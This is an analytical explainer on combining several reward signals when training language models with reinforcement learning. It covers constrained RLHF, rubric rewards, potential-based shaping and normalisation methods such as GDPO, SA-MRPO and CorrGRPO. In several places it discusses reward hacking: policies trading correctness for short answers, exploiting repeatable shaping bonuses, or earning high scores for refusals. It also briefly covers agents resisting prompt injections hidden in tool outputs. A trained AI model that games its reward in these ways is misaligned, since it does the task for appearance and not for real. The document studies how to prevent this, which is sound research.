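The combined score is the sum of $\log \sigma(r_i(x, y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x))$ over all properties, where $r_i(x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ on property $i$, and $r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the score of a reference response that is good enough. Suppose there are two properties and the reference scores 0 on both. A reply that scores 3 on one and −3 on the other gets log σ(3) + log σ(−3) = −0.05 − 3.05 = −3.10. A reply that scores 0 on both gets 2 × log σ(0) = −1.39, so it ranks higher.

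The formula comes from interpreting the scores as probabilities. For a reward model trained on preference pairs, $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that people prefer the response to the reference on property $i$. Wang and colleagues treat this as the probability that the response is "good" on that property. If the judgements on different properties are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability that the response is good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. In the example, the first reply has a probability of 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, of being both accurate and polite, while the second has 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

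The logarithm also fits the way training uses the reward. When developers maximise a reward $u$ with a penalty of strength $\gamma$ for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$, the ideal result is a policy proportional to $\pi_0 \exp(u/\gamma)$. Substituting the log-probability gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, p(\text{good on every property} \mid x, y)^{1/\gamma}$$

The new policy is the original one, reweighted towards responses that are likely to be good in every respect.

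The transform also flattens the reward for responses that score above the reference. Wang and colleagues compare two responses that people would prefer to the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. At $\gamma = 1$, training on raw scores multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by 10, although few people would notice a difference and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably. The transformed reward multiplies it by 1.01. Training therefore focuses on improving poor responses, with little reward for pushing good ones towards extreme scores.

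To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless, using one reward model for each property. For the baseline, they tried nine weighted sums and reported the best. They counted a response as a win if it beat the original model's median on both properties, according to a larger reward model not used in training. The transformed sum won more often at every distance from the original model. It also won when, instead of training, they picked the best of up to 191 sampled responses. In that test, and in training runs that stayed close to the original model, there was little reward hacking to prevent, so they attribute the gain mainly to the AND effect. However, the larger reward model learned from the same preference data as the ones used in training, so it may share some of their errors.

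The method depends on a good choice of reference. Preference data determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant that can differ for every prompt, so a score of 0 has no fixed meaning. When Wang and colleagues used 0 as the reference for every prompt, results were worse than with raw scores. When training for harmlessness alone, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they used a score that 85% of the original model's responses fell below. The references also replace weights, because lowering the reference for one property makes it easier to satisfy and shifts training toward the others.

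Independence is a strong assumption. If two reward models effectively measure the same thing and each gives a response a 50% chance of being good, the true chance that it is good on both is 50%, but the formula counts the property twice and gives 25%. Verifiers do not fit the formula directly either, because a failed check corresponds to a probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. In practice, failing the check rules out a response regardless of its other scores.

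### Maximising one reward subject to thresholds

Sometimes a company wants as much of one property as possible and only enough of another. It might want the support model to solve as many problems as it can while keeping average accuracy at 0.95 or above. *Constrained* reinforcement learning writes this as

$$\max_\pi J_0(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) \ge \theta_i$$

where $J_i(\pi)$ is the average of reward $i$ under the policy and $\theta_i$ is its threshold. A standard way to solve the problem is to give each constraint a weight $\mu_i$, called a Lagrange multiplier, that changes during training:

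$$\max_\pi \min_{\mu \ge 0} \; J_0(\pi) + \sum_i \mu_i \big(J_i(\pi) - \theta_i\big)$$

While accuracy is below the threshold of 0.95, its weight rises and training focuses on it. Once accuracy exceeds the threshold, its weight falls towards zero. The reward at any moment is still a weighted sum, but engineers choose the thresholds instead of the weights, which are learned during training.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used constraints to stop the policy from pushing rewards too high. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of a dialogue. One reward measured overlap with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. As training raised either reward, an independent evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the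 reward value at which the score peaked the *proxy point*. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of values differed from the proxy points found for each reward separately.

Moskovitz and colleagues' best method was designed to hit both proxy points exactly while keeping the policy close to the original model, so it needed multipliers that could become negative and push a reward back down. It scored higher than PPO (an older, widely used reinforcement learning algorithm) with the best fixed weights from ten trial runs, and it remained more stable when they trained for three times as long. Moving the thresholds up or down by 10% made results worse. The evaluation score was an average of automatic text metrics, not human ratings, and the method needs some access to such a score to find the proxy points. They note that the theory guarantees convergence only for the average of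 the policies seen during training, not for the final one.

Constraints on averages allow individual failures. A policy can meet an average accuracy of 0.95 by being completely wrong in 5% of its replies. Xu and colleagues at Meta instead require every response to pass every check. Their method, Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), maximises a reward model's score subject to

$$P\big((x, y) \in \Sigma\big) \ge 1$$

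where $\Sigma$ is the set of prompts and responses that satisfy all constraints, and to a limit on distance from the original model. The checks, which they call judges, are rule-based scripts or LLM classifiers that target known weaknesses of the reward model. In maths, the final answer must be correct, because a reward model may score a wrong solution highly. In ordinary chat, the model must respond to harmless requests, because a reward model may also score refusals highly.

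CGPO has no multipliers to tune. The trainer samples several responses, labels each as passing or failing, and updates the policy to raise the probability of passing responses with high rewards. It can also lower the probability of failing responses with low rewards. If it doesn't, it effectively masks the failures.

Xu and colleagues report that, with a Llama 3 model of 70 billion parameters, CGPO outperformed PPO by 12.5% on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult chat requests, 5% on the coding test HumanEval and 2% on two maths tests. CGPO's coding scores kept rising during training, while PPO's fell sharply partway through, a drop Xu and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. CGPO also gives each task its own judges, reward model and optimiser settings, so these figures do not measure the effect of the constraint alone.

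Later researchers have adjusted both approaches. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplements the method of Moskovitz and colleagues with an LLM-based reward model. It clips each multiplier to between −1 and 1 instead of using the original smooth function to keep it in that range, because the smooth function left multipliers high for too long after the policy had met a constraint. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) includes CGPO in its preliminaries but requires only that the probability of passing every check be greater than zero. Almost any policy meets that condition, so it may be a misprint.

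Two papers from 2026 focus on theory. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* claims to guarantee that the final policy converges, a guarantee that Moskovitz and colleagues lacked. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* learns from a fixed dataset. In one experiment, it maximises a safety score while requiring an average helpfulness score of at least −0.6473. The original policy missed this minimum by 0.2394. After training, the shortfall was 0.0006 on the training data and zero on the test data, and the safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. Both scores came from learned reward models, so the experiment shows that the optimiser can meet a threshold but not that people would find the responses safer.

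### Rubric rewards

A rubric raises the same problem within a single reply, since its criteria have to become one score. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared two ways of doing this. In *explicit aggregation*, an LLM judge checks each criterion separately and a formula combines the results:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge sees the whole list with labels for importance and gives one score from 1 to 10, which the trainer rescales to between 0 and 1.

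Explicit aggregation is a weighted sum and has the same weaknesses as other weighted sums. One published rubric, on the dose of sodium bicarbonate for a patient with severe acidosis, has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall to avoid. In their explicit method, Gunjal and colleagues weight each criterion in these categories at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively, so the weights of all seven criteria add up to 5.3. An answer that recommends the wrong dose but meets every other criterion earns 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, whereas it would score zero with a gate on the dose.

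The pitfall in the same rubric could easily be scored with the wrong sign. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, so that meeting one adds to the score. But this one is met when the answer "does not mention the risks" of correcting the acidosis too quickly, and the dataset gives it a weight of −1. With the positive weight of 0.9, a judge that took the wording literally would reward the omission.

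Dividing by the total weight keeps scores comparable between prompts with different rubrics. In GRPO, this division doesn't change the update, because all rollouts in a group share one rubric and the common factor cancels.

Gunjal and colleagues used about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science training prompts. For each prompt, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. They then trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per prompt and the smaller model GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Implicit aggregation worked best overall. Compared with a judge that gave a score from 1 to 10 without a rubric, it achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics written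 for individual prompts.

The HealthBench gain is larger but is weaker evidence, because GPT-4o-mini also scored that evaluation and the policy may have learned to write answers that score well with that particular model. The science test mostly avoids this problem because a program can usually extract the chosen option.

A further comparison on 1,000 HealthBench prompts suggests where the gains came from:

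| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge with a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Judge with a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer helped almost as much as giving it a rubric written without one, so most of the improvement over the plain judge may come from giving it something specific to check. The exact weights mattered little in a separate test. The full rubric scored 37.2%, and removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, a difference that Gunjal and colleagues consider minimal. A rubric with only the essential criteria scored 34.9%.

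Implicit aggregation saves engineers from tuning weights, but it hides how the judge weighed the criteria. Explicit aggregation records a result for each criterion, which makes faults easier to trace. Wolfe notes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that judges' scores can cluster in one part of the scale, for example mostly 3s out of 5, which leaves few differences between scores within a group. Checking each criterion separately probably reduces this problem but requires more calls to the judge.

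A 2026 successor, *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues), derived rubrics of explicit criteria from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents and used them to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO. The judge saw supporting material that the policy did not. The trained model earned 71.7% of the available reward on held-out rubrics. An untrained model would also meet some criteria, so this figure alone does not measure how much the training added. The model also improved on four maths and science benchmarks that did not come from the documents, which is better evidence that it learned something general.

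A single training run can use both rubrics and verifiers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study that used verifiers for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. Training with both worked better than training with either alone.

### Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Engineers often add a component to help the policy learn, not because they value the behaviour itself. They might give the support model 0.1 for looking up a customer's order, since that usually comes before a good answer. A theorem from 1999 by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell states which additions are safe. Suppose that moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns an extra reward of

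$$F(s, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ assigns a number, called a *potential*, to each state and $\gamma$ is now the discount factor. Then every policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it, and the reverse. If an added reward does not have this form, there is some environment and some task reward for which it changes the best policy.

The proof adds up the extra rewards over a whole rollout. With $\gamma = 1$, the potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the two ends:

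$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of a final state must be zero, which leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$. This term depends only on the starting point, so it cannot favour one way of finishing the task over another. In the boat race, a potential based on progress along the course would have given points for moving forward and taken them back when the boat returned, so circling would have earned nothing.

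The 0.1 reward for an order lookup does not have this form, so a policy could look up the same order ten times and collect 1.0. Setting the potential to 0.1 once the model has looked up the order would fix this. The first lookup would earn 0.1, repeats would earn nothing, and the 0.1 would be subtracted at the end of the chat. Since the total is then the same with or without a lookup, this reward can help only a method that assigns credit to individual steps. Basic GRPO assigns one score to the whole rollout, so adding the reward would have no effect.

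For a language model, the starting state is the prompt. A potential-based reward therefore adds the same total to every rollout for that prompt, so a component that gives two finished responses different scores is not potential-based. Most components that developers add in practice fail this test, including rewards for style, length, format and tone. If a style reward scores one response 0.2 higher than another and the task reward scores it 0.1 lower, the response that is worse at the task gets the higher total. In DeepSeek-R1, for example, the language reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

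A component that fails the theorem's condition can still be harmless on a particular task. In the coding example, a program that passes every test and has perfect style earns the maximum of 1, so if such a program exists, the style reward does not stop the best policy from writing correct code. The theorem also applies only to the best policy, and a policy in training may be far from it. On tasks the policy in training cannot yet solve, the style reward may be the only part of the score that varies.

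## Normalising and weighting rewards during training

A composite reward can rank rollouts as its designers intend and still train a model badly. When engineers sum several rewards, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can give a rollout that satisfies one reward the same advantage as a rollout in another group that satisfies all of them.

### How different rewards become the same advantage

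Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, show the problem with two rollouts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. Suppose one reward is for a correct answer and the other for the right format. On one prompt, the first rollout fails both checks and the second passes one, so the totals are 0 and 1. On another prompt, the first rollout fails both and the second passes both, so the totals are 0 and 2. Liu and colleagues use the standard deviation that divides by *G* − 1, which gives:

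| Totals | Standard deviation | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages with each reward normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | 1.41 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

The second pair of totals is twice as far apart, but its standard deviation is also twice as large. GRPO still gives the better rollout on each prompt a higher advantage, but it gives a rollout that passes both checks on one prompt no larger an advantage than a rollout that passes one check on the other.

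Some variants of GRPO leave out the division, and the two pairs then get ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues calculate that in larger groups this adds only modestly to the number of distinct advantages. They propose Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which changes the order of operations. For rollout $j$ of prompt $i$, the trainer first normalises each reward $k$ within the group:

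$$A_k^{(i,j)} = \frac{r_k^{(i,j)} - \text{mean}(r_k^{(i,1)}, \dots, r_k^{(i,G)})}{\text{std}(r_k^{(i,1)}, \dots, r_k^{(i,G)})}$$

It then adds the results, using any weights the engineer has set:

$$A^{(i,j)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(i,j)}$$

Finally, it normalises the sums over the whole batch of prompts:

$$\hat{A}^{(i,j)} = \frac{A^{(i,j)} - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}$$

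where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The last step keeps advantages from growing as engineers add rewards. It divides every rollout in the batch by the same number, so the ratios between them survive. A batch containing only the two prompts above would end up with ±0.55 and ±1.10. When Liu and colleagues left this step out, some runs failed to converge.

GDPO can still give the same advantage to rollouts with different rewards. Liu and colleagues give the example of three rollouts that score (1, 1, 0) on the first reward and (0, 0, 1) on the second, so each totals 1. The second reward equals one minus the first, so the normalised values are exact opposites, and with equal weights they add up to zero. Liu and colleagues say instead that GDPO would produce nonzero advantages here.

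When two rewards have equal weights, GDPO gives different advantages to rollouts with the same total only if the rewards vary by different amounts within the group. Suppose one of four rollouts is correct but badly formatted, two are wrong but well formatted, and the last fails both checks. The first three each total 1, and GRPO gives each of them +0.58 (dividing by *G* in the standard deviation, as in the rest of this section). Before the batch step, GDPO gives +0.73 to the correct rollout and +0.42 to each of the two well-formatted ones. The correct rollout gets more because correctness is rarer than good formatting in this group, even though the two rewards have equal weights.

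### NVIDIA's experiments

For tool calling, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on 4,000 requests with known correct tool calls. A format reward of 0 or 1 checked the layout. A correctness reward between −3 and 3 compared the tool names, parameter names and parameter values with the reference. They ran each configuration five times, for 100 steps with four rollouts per prompt, and tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use:

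| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better on both measures at both sizes, though by less on the larger model. The reason is less clear. In a plain sum, the gap between a perfect and a worthless tool call is six times the gap between good and bad formatting. Normalising each reward separately removes this imbalance, but dividing the correctness reward by six would also shrink it. The comparison does not show how much of the gain this would have produced under ordinary GRPO.

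In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) tested whether to normalise each reward before summing or sum the rewards first, keeping everything else fixed. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems without reference answers, using one reward for agreement among the rollouts' answers and another for the model's confidence in its tokens. After 280 steps, normalising each reward first reached 67.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 46.5% for summing first. When the rewards were summed first, the confidence reward's gradient was 10 to 20 times as large as the agreement reward's.

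These were single runs, and the two rewards again had very different scales. Normalising the rewards separately also did not make them safe to optimise for long. When Joarder and colleagues removed a penalty on the small share of tokens most responsible for the policy's loss of variety, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260.

In the maths experiment by Liu and colleagues, both rewards were 0 or 1. One was for a correct final answer and the other for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. They trained three models for 500 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt, then tested them with room for 32,000 tokens. The hardest test was AIME 2024, an American competition with 30 problems. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of responses over 4,000 tokens:

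| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures, but every trained model was less accurate than the model it started from, by 0.4 to 9.1 points. The reward allowed models to trade accuracy for brevity, since a short wrong answer earned as much as a long correct one. On the smallest model, both methods reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness later recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO, where it began to decline again after about 400 steps and the longest responses grew longer.

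Across five maths benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons. It tied once and lost four times, each time by less than a point. It had fewer length violations in all 15. Liu and colleagues report no repeat runs for this experiment, and on AIME a gap of two or three points amounts to less than one problem.

For coding, they trained the 7B model for 400 steps on 24,000 problems. With two rewards, one for the share of tests passed and one for fully correct code within the length limit, GDPO raised the pass rate over GRPO by 1.1 to 3.3 points on four benchmarks. When they added a third reward for code that runs without errors, GDPO's pass rate was slightly lower than GRPO's on two benchmarks, equal on one and 0.7 points higher on the last. GDPO still produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses on all four.

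Adding the third reward also lowered GDPO's pass rate on every benchmark, from 48.4% to 45.1% in the worst case. This is probably because GDPO puts each new reward with a weight of 1 on the same scale as the others before summing them, so the reward for passing tests makes up a smaller share of the update.

### Why a smaller weight may change little

A team that cares more about correct answers than short ones might simply lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried this on the 7B model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They then repeated the runs with the length reward conditioned on correctness, so that only a correct answer could earn it. These are the results on AIME, again as accuracy and the share of responses over the limit:

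| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Halving the weight of the unconditioned reward changed violations by only 0.2 points under GRPO and 0.6 under GDPO. Accuracy under GRPO rose slightly with each cut, so the weight had some effect, but halving it did not halve the reward's priority.

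Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the two rewards. A policy can learn to write shorter answers much faster than it can learn to solve competition problems. When every rollout in a group is wrong, only the length reward differs between them, as with the failing programs that differed only in style. GRPO's division then cancels the length weight, so short wrong answers get the same advantage whether the weight is 0.25 or 1.

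GDPO applies its weights after dividing within the group, so a smaller weight on the length reward shrinks its advantages relative to others in the batch. However, the policy will still learn to write short answers unless something else favours longer ones. Once nearly all responses fit the limit, the length reward hardly varies, and lowering its weight gives the policy no reason to write more.

At a weight of 1, conditioning raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the starting model's 55.4%. Violations of the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the starting model's 85.6%. GRPO's accuracy rose less, and its violations rose more. Averaged over all five benchmarks, conditioning raised GDPO's accuracy from 68.8% to 70.4% and left GRPO's at 68.3%.

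The conditioned reward closely resembles the opening example. A wrong answer gets a total reward of 0, a correct but long answer gets 1, and a correct and short answer gets 2. If a group contains wrong answers and its correct answers are either all long or all short, GRPO gives the correct answers the same advantage in both cases.

Liu and colleagues say that weights become more predictable after conditioning, with violations rising steadily as the weight falls. This was true of GRPO, but under GDPO, violations on AIME jumped from 12.3% to 31.9% at the first cut and then stayed almost flat, and accuracy did not improve. Lowering the weight to 0.25 raised GRPO's average accuracy over the five benchmarks to 70.6%, about the same as GDPO's at a weight of 1, but 20.2% of GRPO's responses exceeded the limit, compared with 4.9% of GDPO's.

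### Small and rare differences

Normalising each reward separately can magnify tiny differences between rollouts, a problem the two-rollout example doesn't show. Dividing by the standard deviation makes every reward vary by the same amount in every group where it varies at all, however small the original differences. Suppose an LLM judge scores the tone of four support replies as 0.80, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.81. After normalisation, these become −1, +1, −1 and +1, as far apart as the scores for two right and two wrong answers about refunds. The 0.01 difference is probably noise in the judge, and it would hardly matter in a plain sum unless nothing else in the group varied.

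Rare failures have an even larger effect. Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts are correct, and one of those 8 is the only rollout that exceeds the length limit. Before the batch step, GDPO gives that rollout +1 for correctness and −3.87 for length, or −2.87 in total. Each short wrong answer gets −1 for correctness and +0.26 for length, or −0.74 in total. Training then discourages the long correct answer almost four times as strongly as a short wrong one. GRPO on the summed rewards would give −0.88 to both the long correct answer and each short wrong one.

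A company sometimes wants a rare failure to get a large negative advantage, for example when a reply reveals another customer's address. But normalisation gives an equally large penalty to a rare failure that comes from a faulty checker, and the policy learns nothing useful from it.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, tested this sensitivity by corrupting a length reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths and set the length reward to zero for a fixed share of responses, regardless of their length. Without corruption, training improved correctness by 9.9 to 11.7 points, depending on the method. With GDPO, corrupting 10% of the length rewards lowered correctness by 0.2 points, and corrupting 30% lowered it by 5.9 points, at least half the gain. Each result comes from a single run. The test shows that a noisy minor reward can reduce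 correctness under GDPO, but without a GRPO run for comparison, it doesn't show that the reduction is larger than it would be with a plain sum.

### Weighting rewards by the room left for improvement

Wang and colleagues published their own method in August 2026. Saturation Aware Advantage Reweighting for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization (SA-MRPO) keeps GDPO's separate normalisation but lowers the weight of a reward as the policy masters it. The trainer first computes how much of the reward's range the batch average has covered:

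$$s_k = \frac{\bar{r}_k - r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max} - r_k^{\min}}$$

It then replaces the fixed weight in GDPO's second step with

$$\tilde{w}_k = w_k (1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ controls the strength of the adjustment. At $\gamma = 0$, the method is the same as GDPO.

In the group of 16 rollouts, the length reward averages about 0.94 and correctness averages 0.5. If the batch averages are the same, $\gamma = 1$ reduces their weights to about 0.06 and 0.5. The long correct answer then gets 0.5 × 1 − 0.0625 × 3.87 = +0.26 before the batch step, so training encourages it instead of discouraging it. Wang and colleagues derive the exponent at which such a reversal happens:

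$$\gamma^\star = \frac{\ln \chi}{\ln(b_2 / b_1)}$$

Here $\chi$ is the absolute advantage from the nearly mastered reward divided by the absolute value of the opposing advantage from the other reward, with the original weights included in both. The values $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the fractions of the range not yet covered for the nearly mastered reward and the other reward, respectively. In the example, the reversal happens at ln 3.87 / ln 8, or about 0.65.

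On maths, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, with the largest gain on AIME 2024, from 11.5% to 16.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model. It produced more overlong responses in 10 of the 15, although the rate never exceeded 1.7%. On code, its pass rate was higher on three of four benchmarks and lower on the fourth, and its bug rate was higher on three of the four. The maths figures come from one training run per configuration.

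A further comparison used two or three runs per method and a reward that fell from 1 to 0 as responses grew from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. These are averages over four maths benchmarks, with AIME 2024 also shown separately:

| Method | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 50.0% | 2,212 |
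| GDPO | 42.6% | 22.2% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 25.6% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 28.3% | 856 |

SAW, another 2026 method, sets weights by how much each reward varies, and Wang and colleagues ran their own version of it. SA-MRPO had the highest average of the trained models, but the spread between runs was about two points for both SA-MRPO and SAW, so their order is uncertain. On AIME 2024, every trained model scored far below the starting model, as in NVIDIA's experiment. The paper also reports 33.2% for GRPO, but that run added a format reward and a penalty for moving away from the original model, so the comparison is unfair to GRPO.

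In the corruption test, SA-MRPO lost 2.1 to 2.7 points when 30% of length rewards were wrong, while GDPO lost 5.9. SA-MRPO's smaller loss is somewhat surprising, because false zeros lower the average and make the reward seem further from mastered than it is. Faulty tests can cause the same error without random noise. If they prevent any program from passing more than 80% of the tests, the method treats the missing 20% as room for improvement and keeps directing effort there.

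SA-MRPO also doesn't protect a reward once it is high. In the comparison above, raising $\gamma$ from 0.25 to 1 increased correctness on the training distribution from 0.476 to 0.540 but lowered the average length reward from 0.986 to 0.899. A company might accept that drop for response length. But if a reward checked that support replies promise no unauthorised refunds, an average of 0.98 would leave it only 2% of its original weight at $\gamma = 1$, even though the few remaining failures could be expensive.

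### Scaling by correlation

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, September 2026) starts from a different problem with GRPO. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances and covariances of its parts, so a component with large numbers can determine the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. In the paper's example with three rewards, the third contributes about 91% of the variance, although it is only weakly related to the other two.

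Their method, Correlation-Normalized GRPO (CorrGRPO), keeps the summed reward in the numerator and replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations, which lie between −1 and 1 whatever the scale of the rewards:

$$A^{(j)} = \frac{\sum_k \big(r_k^{(j)} - \bar{r}_k\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sum_l \rho_{kl}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar{r}_k$ is the group's average for reward $k$, and $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between rewards $k$ and $l$ within the group. Rewards that do not vary count as zero in the denominator.

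CorrGRPO does not restore the distinction that motivated GDPO, because it gives the same advantages to a group with reward totals of 0 and 1 as to a group with totals of 0 and 2. In the first group, only one reward varies, so the denominator is 1 and the advantages are ±0.5. In the second, both rewards vary and correlate perfectly, so the four correlations add up to 4, the denominator is 2, and the advantages are again ±0.5.

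The two papers interpret this case differently. Liu and colleagues argue that passing two checks should produce a stronger signal than passing one. Hu and colleagues regard two rewards that rise and fall together as partly redundant, noting that duplicating a reward under CorrGRPO does not double its effect. The first view can be right for rewards such as accuracy and politeness, which are separate achievements even if they coincide in one group. The second can be right when one reward implies the other, as when a program that passes all its tests necessarily runs without errors. Correlations from only two rollouts cannot distinguish these situations.

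All rollouts in a group share the same denominator, so CorrGRPO ranks them as GRPO does. A component with too large a scale still determines which rollouts rank highest, and the method changes only how much each group contributes to the update. Unlike GRPO, CorrGRPO is also sensitive to the overall scale of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten makes the advantages ten times as large. With a single reward, it becomes GRPO without division by the standard deviation.

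Hu and colleagues trained four coding models on 2,641 programming problems. They used seven rewards, with weights from 0.05 for valid syntax to 0.60 for passing every test. The table gives the average share of programs that passed all tests on four benchmarks:

| Model size | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5B | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
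| 3B | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7B | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

CorrGRPO had the best average at every size. The table also includes GDPO results from researchers outside NVIDIA. GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other on three of the four models, so GDPO's advantage does not appear in every setting with several rewards. Hu and colleagues also combined the two new methods by using correlations in GDPO's batch step, but the 7B model's average fell from 48.9% to 48.2%.

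The CorrGRPO paper also covers agents trained to complete tasks while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. On the AgentDojo benchmark, a measure combining task success with resistance to attacks rose from 60.1% under GRPO to 89.6% under CorrGRPO for a 3-billion-parameter model, but fell slightly, from 80.3% to 79.6%, for an 8-billion-parameter model. The rate of successful attacks rose from 0% to 1.5% on one of the two smaller models and from 0.3% to 1.3% on the other. The paper mentions no repeat training runs, and neither it nor the SA-MRPO paper compares CorrGRPO with SA-MRPO.

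### Choosing normalisation and weights

No method performs best in all of these experiments, so a team has to find out which problem it has. The following order starts with the checks that take the least effort.

1. **Measure each component before training.** Score a few hundred groups of rollouts from the starting model, and record each component's average, its standard deviation within groups, and the share of groups in which it varies. Score some rollouts twice to estimate the judge's noise. If tone scores differ by 0.01 between replies and by 0.05 between two readings of the same reply, use a coarser scale or log tone without rewarding it.

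2. **Do not use weights for requirements.** Use a gate or conditioning instead. Conditioning suits a preference for short answers better than a strict limit, since even the best conditioned run on AIME exceeded the limit in 12.3% of responses.

3. **Train a plain weighted sum first, with all components on the same range.** For a total reward $R$, the share of its variance that comes from weighted component $k$ is $\text{Cov}(w_k r_k, R) / \text{Var}(R)$, and these shares add up to 1. If style has a weight of 0.1 but supplies 0.8 of the variance in most groups, the policy is mainly learning style. Failing every test may be the reason, in which case easier problems would help more than a new weight.

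4. **Try separate normalisation if the components are reliable but differ widely in spread.** Adding a constant to each standard deviation limits the effect of tiny differences. With a constant of 0.1, the tone scores of 0.80 and 0.81 become about ±0.05 instead of ±1. The experiments above do not test a constant this large, so the team should compare runs with and without it. The batch step also affects how much each task contributes when several tasks share a batch.

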